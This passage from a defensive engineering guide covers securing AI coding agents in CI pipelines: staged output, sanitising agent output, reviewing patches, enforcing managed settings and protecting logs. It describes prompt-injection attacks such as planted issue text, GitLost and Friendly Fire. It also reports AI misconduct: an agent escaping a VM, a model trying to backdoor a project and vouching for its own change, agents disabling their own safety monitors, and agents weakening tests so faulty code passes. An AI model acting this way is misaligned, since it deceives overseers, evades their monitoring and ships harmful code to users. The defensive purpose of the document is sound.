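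Pull requests can follow the same pattern, where the agent reads the change as text and posts comments. The agent's review should never count towards the approvals a change needs before merging. When Isbarov and colleagues removed only the agent's ability to merge, all nine attacks still worked, including four that corrupted the review. A maintainer who trusted one of those reviews could have merged the flawed code by hand.

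## Checking agent output before a pipeline uses it

The triage agent at the end of the previous section never changes an issue itself. It fills in a form, and a job without a model checks the form and applies the labels. In this arrangement, called staged output, a program holds the agent's proposed change and checks it before a separate process applies it.

**Once an agent has read untrusted content, its output is untrusted too**, so it needs checking whatever the agent's job is. A sentence planted in a bug report can change the label the agent picks, a line in its patch or a note it saves for later, and nothing in the output shows which parts the sentence affected. Later programs in the pipeline often trust the output anyway. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a malicious tool feeds instructions to one agent and then reaches others because the agents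 trust each other's messages.

### Forms of output and what uses them

| Output | What uses it | How it can do harm | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command or script | A shell | Runs with the permissions of whoever starts it | Let the agent choose from fixed operations instead of writing commands |
| Structured data, such as a label or an issue number | A script | Contains an unexpected value, or text that the script runs as code | Use a strict schema and a list of permitted values |
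| Patch | CI pipeline, reviewers and finally customers | Adds hostile code, or changes what the pipeline runs | Apply it in a separate job, and have owners review sensitive files |
| Comment or report | People, websites and other agents | Leaks data, links to a hostile site or misleads the reader | Remove links and secrets, and limit length and number |
| Package name | An installer | Leads to a hostile package | Look it up in the company's catalogue |
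| Saved memory | Later sessions | Carries planted instructions into another run | Keep notes from untrusted runs away from trusted ones |
| Message to another agent | An agent with different permissions | Steers that agent | Send fields instead of prose, and limit what the receiver can do |

Commands need the strictest rule because no filter can reliably tell a harmless command from a harmful one. If a job only restarts one of three test servers, the agent can return the server's name, and a script containing the three commands can run the matching one.

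### Sanitising data and text

A schema lists the fields a program expects and the type of value each one holds. A script that applies a strict schema rejects missing fields, extra fields and values of the wrong type. It should then compare each value with a list of permitted ones and confirm that anything the value refers to, such as an issue, exists. If a check fails, the script should reject the output, because repairing a bad value means guessing the intended one.

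A check that relies on a model's label has to match the label exactly. GitHub's *Threat Detection* includes a sample script that sends an agent's output to Llama Guard, a model that labels text "safe" or "unsafe". The script passes the output if the reply contains "safe", so it also passes output labeled "unsafe".

A script should never insert an agent's text into a shell command, a database query or a template, because some characters have a special meaning there and can make the text part of the instructions. The script should write the text to a file or pass it separately as data, which database systems have supported for decades.

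Comments and reports need several kinds of cleaning:

- **Links:** Links and images can carry stolen data out, so the script should remove any that point to a site not on a short list.
- **Secrets:** The script should remove known credentials and anything that looks like one. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) rates this second kind of search as only moderately effective, because a credential in an unfamiliar format or a disguised form can get through. Keeping the credential out of the agent's reach, for example with a proxy, is much safer.
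- **Hidden text and mentions:** The script should delete hidden comments and disable mentions that would notify people or start another agent.

GitHub's own cleaning of agent output has gaps. The specification exempts text inside code blocks, so a hostile command can survive there for a reader to copy. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the first ten mentions of bots such as `@copilot` also stay active by default, though a team can lower that number. The two documents give different defaults for link filtering. One describes a list of GitHub's own sites, and the other describes an empty list that filters nothing. A team should therefore set the list itself and check it with a test link.

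The last control is a cap on the number of changes. By default, a workflow on GitHub can create one issue and post one comment per run. If a team raises the limit for issues to three and the agent asks for five, GitHub creates none of them. Rejecting all five is sensible because the agent may have gone wrong before the fourth request. But the cap applies to each run separately. If a stranger files 200 issues and each one starts a run, the agent can still post 200 comments, so the workflow also needs a limit on runs.

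### How GitHub stages an agent's changes

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product described in the section on credentials, uses staged output for the agent's changes to GitHub:

1. The team lists the operations that the agent may request, such as adding a label. In GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance, the system blocks any unlisted operation before it reaches GitHub's API.
2. The agent works with read-only access. To request a change, it calls a tool, and a program called the gateway checks the request's fields and records the request in a file. The gateway cannot contact GitHub's API either.
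3. After the agent finishes, a detection job gives the recorded requests, any patch and the workflow's instructions to a model. The model reports whether it sees prompt injection, a leaked secret or a malicious patch.
4. If the detection job passes the output, a separate job checks the fields again, counts the requests, cleans the text and confirms that the agent may change the target repository.
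5. That job then makes the changes, with only the permissions they need. A job that creates issues, for example, can write to issues but not to code.

The agent has little control over where a change goes. A comment normally goes to the issue or pull request that started the run, and the agent can name a different one only if the team allows it. Changes can go to other repositories only if those repositories are explicitly listed.

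Most of the checks are deterministic, which means that they follow fixed rules and give the same result each time.

| Check | Type | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is this operation on the team's list? | Deterministic | Harmful use of a permitted operation |
| Does the request have the right fields, and is it within the cap? | Deterministic | False information in the right format |
| Does the text contain unlisted links, hidden comments or known secrets? | Deterministic | Disguised secrets and misleading prose |
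| May the agent change this repository? | Deterministic | A list that is too broad |
| Does the patch change a protected file? | Deterministic | Hostile code in an ordinary file |
| Does the output look like an attack? | Model | An attack that persuades or confuses the model |

The detection model has no write access, so an attacker who misleads it gains only a wrong verdict. However, it reads text that the attacker may have influenced, and by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so a trick that works on one may work on the other. A team can choose a different engine or add conventional scanners, such as TruffleHog, which searches for secrets. *Threat Detection* gives no figure for how many attacks the model misses, so the policy should treat the model as an extra layer and rely on the fixed checks for anything that matters.

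GitHub normally blocks all the changes if the model reports a threat or the detection job fails. Teams can choose a milder warning mode instead. Under the specification, this mode still posts comments and opens pull requests, with a prominent warning attached. It drops changes that give a reviewer nothing to read first, such as adding a label, closing an issue or merging code. If the agent tried to add commits to an existing pull request, GitHub opens a new one instead. If the detection model crashes, warning mode still lets comments through with a notice. A workflow that answers strangers should use the blocking mode, because a public comment can leak private data even with a warning attached.

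Staged output doesn't mean a person has approved the change. GitHub notes that some configured outputs publish content or merge pull requests automatically. For actions that need a named person's approval, the team can put the write job in a protected environment, a GitHub feature that holds a job until a required reviewer approves it. GitHub also has a setting called `staged`, which previews changes without making them. Running a new workflow in this mode for a week is an easy way to see what the agent would have done.

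### A label and a summary on their way to a release

Suppose a triage agent reads each new public issue and returns a label and a one-line summary. At release time, a script groups the summaries by label and publishes them as release notes.

In the unsafe version, the workflow inserts both values into the command that publishes the release. A stranger's issue leads the agent to write a summary that contains shell syntax. The shell treats part of the summary as a second command and runs it with the release job's publishing token. This works even though the agent has no shell or token, because the release job has both. Quoting the summary isn't a reliable fix, since GitHub Actions inserts the text before the shell interprets the line.

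In the safe version, the agent returns a small form:

`{"label": "bug", "summary": "Export fails when a file name contains a space"}`

| Stage | Unsafe version | Safe version |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the form | None | A job without credentials accepts exactly two fields |
| Using the label | Goes straight into the command | Must be `bug`, `feature` or `docs`, and a script looks up the matching heading |
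| Using the summary | Goes straight into the command | Must be one line of up to 120 characters with no links, and a script saves it in a draft file |
| Human review | None | A maintainer compares the draft with the issues and merges it |
| Publishing | The shell interprets the agent's text | The release job reads the merged file as data |

The form has no issue number because the workflow already knows which issue started the run. The maintainer's review also satisfies the earlier rule that nothing from an outsider's job should go directly to the release workflow. Even after the review, the release job should read the notes from a file, because a maintainer checking the wording could easily miss a stray character.

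The safe version prevents the agent's text from running as a command, but the text can still be wrong. The agent could label a new feature as a bug fix, and the label would pass because it is on the list of allowed labels, so nothing important should depend on the label, such as whether customers receive the update automatically. A summary that describes a trivial fix as an urgent security update would also pass every automatic check, and only the maintainer could catch it.

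### Patches from an agent

The pipeline should control how it applies a patch, what runs before a person has read the patch, and which files need an owner's approval. No schema can make a patch safe, because a patch can contain any code.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes exporting an agent's commits as a patch. A separate job then applies the patch to a new branch in its own copy of the repository. A clean copy matters because the agent can edit the Git settings in its working folder, and some of those settings name programs that Git will run. The job then opens a draft pull request, and the agent cannot change its draft status. By default, GitHub refuses a patch that touches more than 100 files or exceeds 1,024 kilobytes.

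Patches often include new tests, and running them executes code the agent wrote. If CI starts automatically, that code runs before anyone has read it, possibly with the pipeline's credentials. Pull requests from GitHub Agentic Workflows don't trigger CI by default, which prevents this. Teams that want test results before they review the code can run the tests on a disposable machine with no credentials or network access, and start the full pipeline only after a person has read the patch.

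Passing tests are also weaker evidence than usual when the agent wrote them. An agent can get a faulty change to pass by deleting or weakening a test. The pipeline should run the main branch's existing tests against the new code as well, and the reviewer should look at changes to tests separately.

Some files need a review from their human owner, because they affect what happens on later runs:

| File | Why an owner has to read the change |
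|---|---|
| Workflow files | They control what CI runs and which secrets it receives |
| Dependency lists and lock files | They control which outside code every build installs |
| Instruction files and agent settings | Later agents load them as guidance or run commands from them |
| `CODEOWNERS` | It names the people who must review each part of the repository |
| Build scripts, container definitions and test set-up | They run during builds and tests |

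GitHub protects the first four groups by default. It also protects the README and several other common documents, because agents often load them as context. Its list includes only a few build scripts and omits Makefiles and Dockerfiles, so a team has to protect those itself. It can do this by setting `allowed-files`, which rejects any patch that touches a file outside a given list.

GitHub's documents also differ on the default when a patch changes a protected file. *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes refusal, while *Threat Detection* describes GitHub opening the pull request and attaching a review that requests changes. The team should choose one explicitly.

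An agent that updates dependencies has to edit protected files. The team can exempt the files the agent needs, but the exemption should be narrow. An exemption for `package.json` covers every file of that name in the repository, whereas `/package.json` covers only the one in the top folder. The owner should still approve each change before it merges.

### Packages that an agent chooses

An agent may invent a package name or choose a hostile package. OWASP warns that AI assistants frequently suggest names that differ slightly from real package names. The Five Eyes agencies describe the corresponding attack, in which someone publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name. Planted text can also lead the agent to a hostile package.

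The pipeline should treat the agent's choice as a request:

1. A script looks for the exact name in the company's package mirror.
2. If the package is there, the script installs the reviewed version, whatever version the agent asked for. OWASP notes that models often suggest versions that were current during training but now have known flaws.
3. If it isn't, the installation stops. A person finds the package through the project's official site, checks who publishes it and decides whether the job needs it at all.
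4. Before the change merges, an audit tool compares the full dependency list with published flaws, and CI fails if it finds one.

The audit in the fourth step can't catch everything, since a hostile package from this morning won't appear in any list of known flaws.

### Memory and messages between agents

Notes that an agent saves for later runs can preserve a planted instruction long after the original issue is gone. GitHub separates saved memory into four trust levels based on what a run may read, from only merged code to anything. A run can use notes from its own level or a more trusted one, but it cannot write notes for a more trusted run. A triage agent that reads strangers' issues therefore can't leave notes for an agent that reads only merged code. Teams that build their own memory can get much the same protection by keeping a separate folder for each trust level.

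Messages between agents need a similar separation. If a triage agent passes a fixed label and an issue number to a coding agent, a script can check both. If it passes a paragraph explaining the bug, the coding agent reads text that a stranger may have influenced. Having another model rewrite the paragraph doesn't solve the problem, because that model can also follow any instructions planted in it. The remaining protection is to limit the receiving agent's permissions, as the section on credentials recommends.

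### What format checks cannot do

GitLost, the attack described in the section on credentials, used a permitted output. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) identifies that output as the `add-comment` tool. Checking the type of operation or the number of comments would not have stopped the attack. Cleaning the output wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because the leaked text didn't need to contain a link or a password.

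GitHub's specification lists content that seems legitimate but is inappropriate as a remaining risk. Format checks cannot show whether a summary is accurate or a recommendation is honest. Free text that a person or another agent has to interpret stays untrusted even after it passes every check.

A workflow that accepts only checked fields can meet the AI Now Institute's condition that pipelines sanitise their input, but one that passes on free text can meet it only partly. Teams can often avoid free text. The triage agent in the previous section, for example, picks from a few standard replies, so a stranger can influence which reply appears but not what it says. If a job needs free text, the workflow should label it as agent output based on outside content and link to the original so the reader can check it.

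## Using agent findings in security decisions

An agent's report can pass every format check and still be wrong, which matters most when someone uses it to decide whether something is safe. Security teams now use agents to help approve dependencies, clear code reviews, rank vulnerabilities, close alerts and accept fixes. The AI Now Institute advises against all of these uses if the agent reads untrusted data, while several governments and the largest AI companies encourage them. A policy can draw on both positions because an agent's warning is much better evidence than its finding that something is safe.

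### What AI scanning has found

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* lists code scanning, patch ranking and alert triage among the useful tasks for AI, although the agency also wrote some of the most cautious advice on agents.

The largest results come from Project Glasswing, which since April 2026 has provided organisations that secure critical software with access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* notes, so outsiders can't check it.

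Anthropic's own scanning of open-source projects is easier to examine, because outside security firms try to reproduce a share of the findings. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
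| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* counts 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases, with 472 fixes merged so far. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the models produce many false positives, so Trail of Bits engineers reproduce the evidence for every finding and reassess its severity before a maintainer sees it.

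These programmes show that agents find many real flaws, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer will not fix. Maintainers can be much stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. Nobody at Anthropic reviews that scanner's findings before maintainers receive them.

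VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it traces to Anthropic. This is a weak criticism, since scanning is meant to find flaws before attackers do. The shortage of fixes is a stronger criticism. VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, and even the 629 fixes on the dashboard cover only 12% of the flaws reported.

Defenders also have less time to fix flaws than they used to. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, because different models increasingly find the same bugs (Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026)). If a company refuses to scan its code with AI, an attacker using AI may find the flaws first.

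### AI Now's case against

AI Now's objection is based on its Friendly Fire attack, in which agents reviewing a library ran the attacker's program. Two of the models sometimes noticed a mismatch in the planted files and still ran the program.

A human reviewer would normally stop on finding that a library's files differ from the official release. The models had this evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so the policy should not leave that decision to a model. A script can compare the files and halt the review if they don't match.

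The AI Now Institute also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether they saw any prompt injection attempts in the library. Neither found the planted text. The institute warns that if companies use agents to vet automatic dependency updates, the vetting itself would trigger the attack.

AI Now doubts that a sandbox would contain such an attack, and a later test gives that view some support. OpenAI's partner Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a virtual machine used to confine agents, and the model escaped three times. An attacker whose program runs on a review machine may not have such a capable model, but the result is a good reason to keep credentials off that machine.

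Another part of AI Now's argument has become harder to defend. In July it called AI's offensive abilities unsubstantiated, and so saw little reason to accept the risks of defensive agents. In October Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 trials of multistage cyber operations when its safeguards allowed red-team work.

Glasswing's partners looked for flaws in their own systems, whereas in Friendly Fire somebody had altered the code to deceive the reviewer. An agent can be excellent at the first task and unreliable at the second, and a company that reviews outside code cannot know beforehand whether that code is meant to deceive the reviewer.

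### When the author can write to the reviewer

A conventional scanner applies fixed rules to a file. An agent also reads the code comments, commit messages and change description, all of which the code's author can write. A malicious author can therefore use this text to try to persuade the agent that the code is safe, without giving it any instructions.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could get vulnerable code past Claude Code and CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool. The researchers made private copies of 20 real projects and proposed changes that would reintroduce 33 known vulnerabilities. When the changes were described neutrally, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33. Simple claims of expertise or safety hardly helped the attacker and sometimes raised suspicion. But when the researchers could first test their attempts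 on their own copy of the reviewer, 32 of the 33 changes passed.

Hiding the description from the reviewer restored 16 of the lost rejections, and hiding the commit messages and code comments as well restored another 12. The remaining four changes had passed even with a neutral description. Reviewing the code without any of this text first is therefore worthwhile for any outside contribution, although the reviewer also loses some honest explanations.

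Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest removing AI security review from the pipeline for untrusted contributors, because it may create false confidence. A less drastic solution is to let the agent report problems but give it no way to approve anything. Its report form can have a field for findings but none for "safe".

Models also accept false reassurance from tools. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models from four vendors C and C++ functions to check, together with notes from a code analyser. Notes that falsely claimed a safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely claimed a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, probably because the models looked for the check and found it. The models saw each function by itself, so an agent with a whole repository might behave differently.

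### The asymmetric rule

These results support a rule that treats the two kinds of answer differently:

**A finding that someone can reproduce may add work or block a release. The absence of a finding may not remove a check.**

The numbers show why. Assume that one package in 1,000 is malicious, which is not far from the one in 600 that researchers found among public agent skills. Assume also that the agent flags 1% of good packages. If *m* is the share of malicious packages, *d* the share of those that the agent detects and *f* the share of good packages it flags, the chance that a package with a clean verdict is malicious is:

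*m*(1 − *d*) / [*m*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*)]

With a detection rate of 90%, the chance that a package is malicious despite a clean verdict is 0.0001 / 0.98911, or about 1 in 9,900, roughly a tenth of the chance for an unexamined package. If attackers learn to mislead the agent and cut detection to 30%, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,400, barely better than the original 1 in 1,000. The drop to 30% is an assumption, but rejections in the code-review experiment fell much further, from 29 of 33 to one.

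The table applies these rates to 10,000 packages, 10 of them malicious. It assumes that a person at the company already reviews each package and catches half of the malicious ones, whether or not the agent does.

| | Agent detects 90% | Agent detects 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages flagged | 9 | 3 |
| Good packages flagged | About 100 | About 100 |
| Malicious packages with a clean verdict | 1 | 7 |
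| Get through if a person still reviews every package | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Get through if a clean verdict skips the review | 1 | 7 |

Without the agent, five malicious packages would get through. Adding the agent and keeping the review would let fewer through at either detection rate. Using the agent to skip the review would let fewer through than having no agent if detection is 90%, but more if it is 30%. The company can't reliably tell which rate applies, because attackers influence it and don't report their successes.

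The calculation also shows why a finding needs to be reproduced before it blocks anything. Even with 90% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate, only about one flagged package in 12 is malicious. Real false-alarm rates may be far higher. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity? (2026)*, leading models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of harmless code samples as vulnerable. The models were looking for coding flaws rather than malicious packages, but at a 15% rate, a reviewer of 10,000 packages would have to clear about 1,500 false alarms.

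### Five decisions under the rule

| Decision | What a finding may do | What a clean verdict may not do | What should settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a dependency | Keep the package out of the company mirror | Shorten the review or the waiting period | A person's review of the pinned version and a trial run on a disposable machine |
| Clearing a code review | Require a change before merging | Count as an approval | A reviewer who has read the code |
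| Ranking vulnerabilities | Move a flaw up the list | Extend the deadline for fixing it | Known attacks, and whether the company uses the affected code |
| Closing an alert | Raise its priority or add evidence | Close it | The original logs, or a fixed rule that covers the case |
| Accepting a fix | Send the patch back | Mark the flaw as fixed | A failed attempt to reproduce the flaw, and the owner's review |

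Ranking flaws by severity is the easiest use of agent findings to get wrong, because a low rank can delay a fix for months without anyone deciding to ignore the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives results for 1,752 reported flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed that 90.6% were real, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. These errors waste time by putting minor flaws near the top of the list. The figures do not measure how often the model rated a serious flaw as minor, which a company needs to know before it uses the model's ratings to postpone fixes.

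The rule is most burdensome for alerts, because a security team may get thousands a day. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a platform that analysts trust because it suppresses false positives. But attackers can put text into the logs an agent reads, for example through the name of a file or an account, and the agency also recommends safeguards against planted instructions when AI systems take in logs.

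A team can reduce the work by writing fixed rules for common harmless alerts, such as a scheduled scan from a known server, and letting the agent sort the rest. If the team still can't review every alert, it should at least check a random sample of those the agent would have closed. This can reveal that the agent is dismissing real attacks, but it can't prove the agent reliable. By the earlier calculation for tests with no successes, finding no real attacks in a sample of 300 would still be compatible with real attacks making up as much as about 1% of the alerts the agent would close.

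The policy should also limit how long an agent's finding can block a release, because anyone who can provoke false alarms could otherwise hold up releases, including urgent security fixes. An unconfirmed finding might pause a release for one working day while somebody tries to reproduce it. After that, the release owner decides whether to proceed and records the reason.

### What counts as independent evidence

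Evidence is independent if whoever misled the agent would have to do something else to corrupt it. Four kinds are useful:

- **A reproduced test.** Someone other than the agent runs the test on a clean machine and sees the flaw. Reproduction can confirm a finding, but failing to reproduce one does not show that the code is safe.
- **A signature.** A valid digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file. It doesn't show that the contents are harmless, and a thief with the key can sign a poisoned release.
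- **A deterministic scanner.** It applies the same rules however persuasive the description is, but finds only what its rules cover. Its results should go straight to the person deciding, because an agent could leave some out of its summary.
- **A person who has not read the agent's summary.** Liu and Gao cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to decide before seeing it. A reviewer should therefore write down a first judgement and only then open the agent's findings.

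The calculation above is based on the assumption that a person reviews as carefully with an agent as without one. A reviewer who sees "no problems found" first may be less careful, which is another reason to read in this order.

An agent's opinion of its own work is not independent evidence. In a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 vouched for its own harmful contribution, and a person who read the change caught it (The Hacker News, *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing*, 2026).

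### Whether a second model is independent

Companies often use a second model to check the first, and this can help because the two sometimes catch different problems. If each model misses 10% of malicious packages and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. But if the same trick works on both models, 10% still get through, and the second check raises confidence without catching any more packages.

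The evidence suggests that much of the failure is shared across models. Friendly Fire worked unchanged on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. In Liu and Gao's replication with seven new models, false reassurance again influenced verdicts more than false alarms did. But Liu and Gao also cite a test of 100 samples in which hostile comments had no significant effect on leading models.

Changing the second model's input probably helps more than changing its vendor. The model can receive the code without the author's description and comments, or check one claim at a time. Liu and Gao had a separate call check each of the analyser's claims against the code. With false reassurance present, this raised accuracy by 12 percentage points for one model and by six for another, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

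A second model is worth running for the extra flaws it finds, which can go through the same reproduction step. Two clean verdicts should count no more than one, even if the models are very different, and a person still reviews the package.

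## Enforcing the policy and responding to incidents

A rule that a person must review every package protects a company only if developers can't easily skip the review. Many developers skip the protections in their tools. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

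These figures cover Claude Code users in general, so a company with careful habits may do better. A rule that allows one harmless command also poses little risk. But Gusto found that constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off, so it adopted auto mode. The policy therefore needs settings that developers can't override but that let ordinary work through.

### Turning written rules into settings

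Codex administrators can set requirements, which users can't change, and managed defaults, which users can change during a session. Any rule that protects secrets or live systems belongs in the requirements. Claude Code's equivalent is managed settings, which take precedence over the developer's own settings, the repository's settings and command-line options.

| Written rule | Codex requirement | Claude Code managed setting |
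|---|---|---|
| Nobody turns off the agent's checks | `allowed_sandbox_modes`, leaving out full access | `disableBypassPermissionsMode` |
| Developers can't pre-approve risky commands | Command rules that forbid or prompt | `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` |
| Agents contact only approved addresses | `managed_allowed_domains_only` | `allowManagedDomainsOnly` |
| Agents use only approved MCP servers | `mcp_servers` | `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` |
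| Only the company's hooks run | `allow_managed_hooks_only` | `allowManagedHooksOnly` |

Claude Code's setting discards all of the developers' own command rules. Codex keeps them but applies the strictest rule that matches, so a company rule that requires approval for starting a shell applies even if the developer's rules allow it.

One of OpenAI's example requirements bans the `never` approval policy, but the set-up recommended earlier for unknown code uses that policy so that blocked commands simply fail. Codex reads cloud-managed requirements first, and a file on the machine can't loosen them. The administrator can leave approval policies out of the cloud settings and put them in each machine's own file, because Codex uses that file for anything the cloud settings leave unset.

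### When the settings don't apply

An administrator can deliver Claude Code's settings through a web console, a device-management tool or a file on each machine. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that Claude Code by default uses only the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores nearly everything in the others. For example, if a company has a policy file on every laptop and a colleague sets one preference in the web console, which ranks higher, Claude Code stops applying most of the file and shows no warning. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can combine the sources by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge` in the highest-ranked one.

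Codex avoids this problem by merging its sources field by field. But it has a similar problem with user groups, because a developer in two groups gets only the first matching group's requirements.

Coverage also depends on where a session runs. Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's servers don't read the policy file on a laptop. Cowork sessions on a laptop read that file but ignore the web console. A company that uses both products therefore has to set the policy in both the file and the console.

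Mistakes in a policy file can remove protection too. If the file isn't valid JSON, Claude Code ignores all of it. If one setting is invalid, Claude Code usually drops that setting and applies the rest. For a few settings, such as the list of approved MCP servers, it instead blocks everything until someone corrects the error. Before sending a change to everyone, an administrator should install it on one machine and run `/status`, which shows the source in use and any that Claude Code skipped.

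Developers with administrator rights on their laptops can edit the policy file. Device-management software can restore it on a schedule, but the altered version stays in place until then. Mistral calls the equivalent feature of its coding tool "a distribution mechanism, not a security control" and advises customers to put anything users must never reach behind a server-side control.

### Controls outside the developer's machine

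Server-side controls also cover agents that the company never approved, since Claude Code's settings have no effect on another vendor's tool.

On the code host, the main branch should accept changes only through a pull request that a colleague has approved. This should also apply to administrators, and no agent's token should be able to edit the rule. Then even a developer who has disabled every check on their laptop can't send an agent's work straight to customers.

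A company firewall can block public package indexes and any model providers the company doesn't use, but only on machines and networks the company manages. The code host can refuse logins from unmanaged devices to prevent developers from using agents on home computers instead.

### Widening access in stages

If a company widens agents' access gradually, it needs a way to decide when to expand and when to roll back. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend continuous evaluation for this. For coding agents, the phases could look like this:

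| Stage | What agents may do | Evidence that justifies starting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read internal code for ten volunteers | The sandbox tests pass on each operating system in use |
| 2 | Edit, build and test internal code in a sandbox | Every volunteer's machine shows the company policy, and all their sessions appear in the logs |
| 3 | Run unknown code on disposable machines | 1,000 editing sessions without a serious unauthorised action |
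| 4 | Run unattended jobs with staged output | Network logs show that the disposable machines contacted only the model, and the security team has completed a hijack drill |
| 5 | Use narrow write credentials on live systems | The owner of each system has checked a sample of the agent's staged changes and found none that would have done harm |

Even after 1,000 sessions without a serious unauthorised action, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, by the calculation used earlier for tests with no successes. At that rate, a company running 200 sessions a day would see such an action roughly every two days. So stage 3 adds only disposable machines, where little can go wrong, and write access to live systems comes last. If the evidence for a stage no longer supports it, the agents go back a stage until someone has found out why.

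The same records show whether the rules are too tight. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network limits block or prompt its staff and where the rollout needs adjusting. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one denial by the classifier. A rate several times higher probably means the rules obstruct normal work, and a rate of zero may mean the classifier isn't running.

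Vendors can also change an agent's default settings without the company's approval. Anthropic, for example, has said it will make auto mode the default for enterprise customers after emailing their administrators. Administrators can set `defaultMode` in managed settings to keep the company's chosen mode until someone reviews the new default.

### Exceptions

Every policy needs exceptions, because some tools don't work under its limits. Each exception should cover one rule for a named group of people, with an owner who answers for it and a date when it ends. A record might read:

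> **Exception:** the reporting team may run its database client outside the sandbox
> **Reason:** the client can't connect through the sandbox's proxy
> **Extra protection:** a login that can only read the reporting database
> **Owner:** the head of reporting
> **Ends:** 31 January 2027

Software should enforce each exception's end date. In Claude Code, an administrator can put each exception in its own small file in the `managed-settings.d` folder on the machines it covers, and the device-management tool can delete the file on that date. This method can add an item to a list of allowed items but can't remove one from a list of forbidden items, because Claude Code combines the lists from all the files. A team that needs to remove a forbidden item must have a different main file.

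If a team asks to renew the same exception twice, the rule probably doesn't suit their work, and the policy's owner should consider changing it for everyone.

### What to record

After an incident, an investigator needs to know what the user asked for, what the agent read, what it did, who allowed it and where data could have gone.

| Record | Details to keep |
|---|---|
| Request | The person, the agent's identity, the time and, where policy allows, the text of the prompt |
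| Content read | The path and commit hash of each file, and a full copy of issues and web pages, because their authors can change them later |
| Commands and tool calls | The full command, its result and the files it changed |
| Approvals | The exact action, and whether a rule, a classifier or a named person allowed it |
| Network decisions | The address, the time, and whether the proxy allowed the connection |

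Ordinary security software records that a program started or a file changed, but not why. Codex can export its events, including prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network decisions, in OpenTelemetry, a standard format. This export is off by default, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Security*. Codex also saves a full record of each session in the developer's Codex folder, but that copy is weak evidence after a hijack because code running under the developer's account may have changed it.

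At OpenAI, when security software on a computer reports that Codex did something unusual, an AI triage agent uses the logs to review the original request, the agent's tool calls and their results, the approvals and any network blocks. It gives its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the behaviour was expected, an honest mistake or something to escalate. The team's review is essential because an attacker's text in the tool results could mislead the triage agent.

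### Keeping the logs out of the agent's reach

The two OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring, mentioned in the first section, show why logs need protection from the agents they record. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, one agent was told not to send messages on the workplace chat service and decided that this also covered automatic security alerts. The other left out a safety monitor while copying existing code. OpenAI says both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI found several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

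OpenAI is still testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored. A company doesn't need the answer to fix its own set-up, because in both cases the agent's ordinary work could change whether the monitoring operated. Logging should instead run outside anything the agent can edit:

- The agent program sends each record immediately to a server that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes or deletions.
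- Neither the agent nor the developer running it has a login to that server.
- An administrator fixes the destination. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* explains that a repository's own Codex settings can't redirect these records, though a developer's personal settings might if the administrator hasn't set the destination.
- A separate system raises an alarm when records stop arriving.

Missing log records look the same as a day with little agent activity, so the security team can compare two independent sources, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. If the model provider's usage page shows 120 sessions on Tuesday and the log server has 117, someone should find the other three.

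### Recording what developers type

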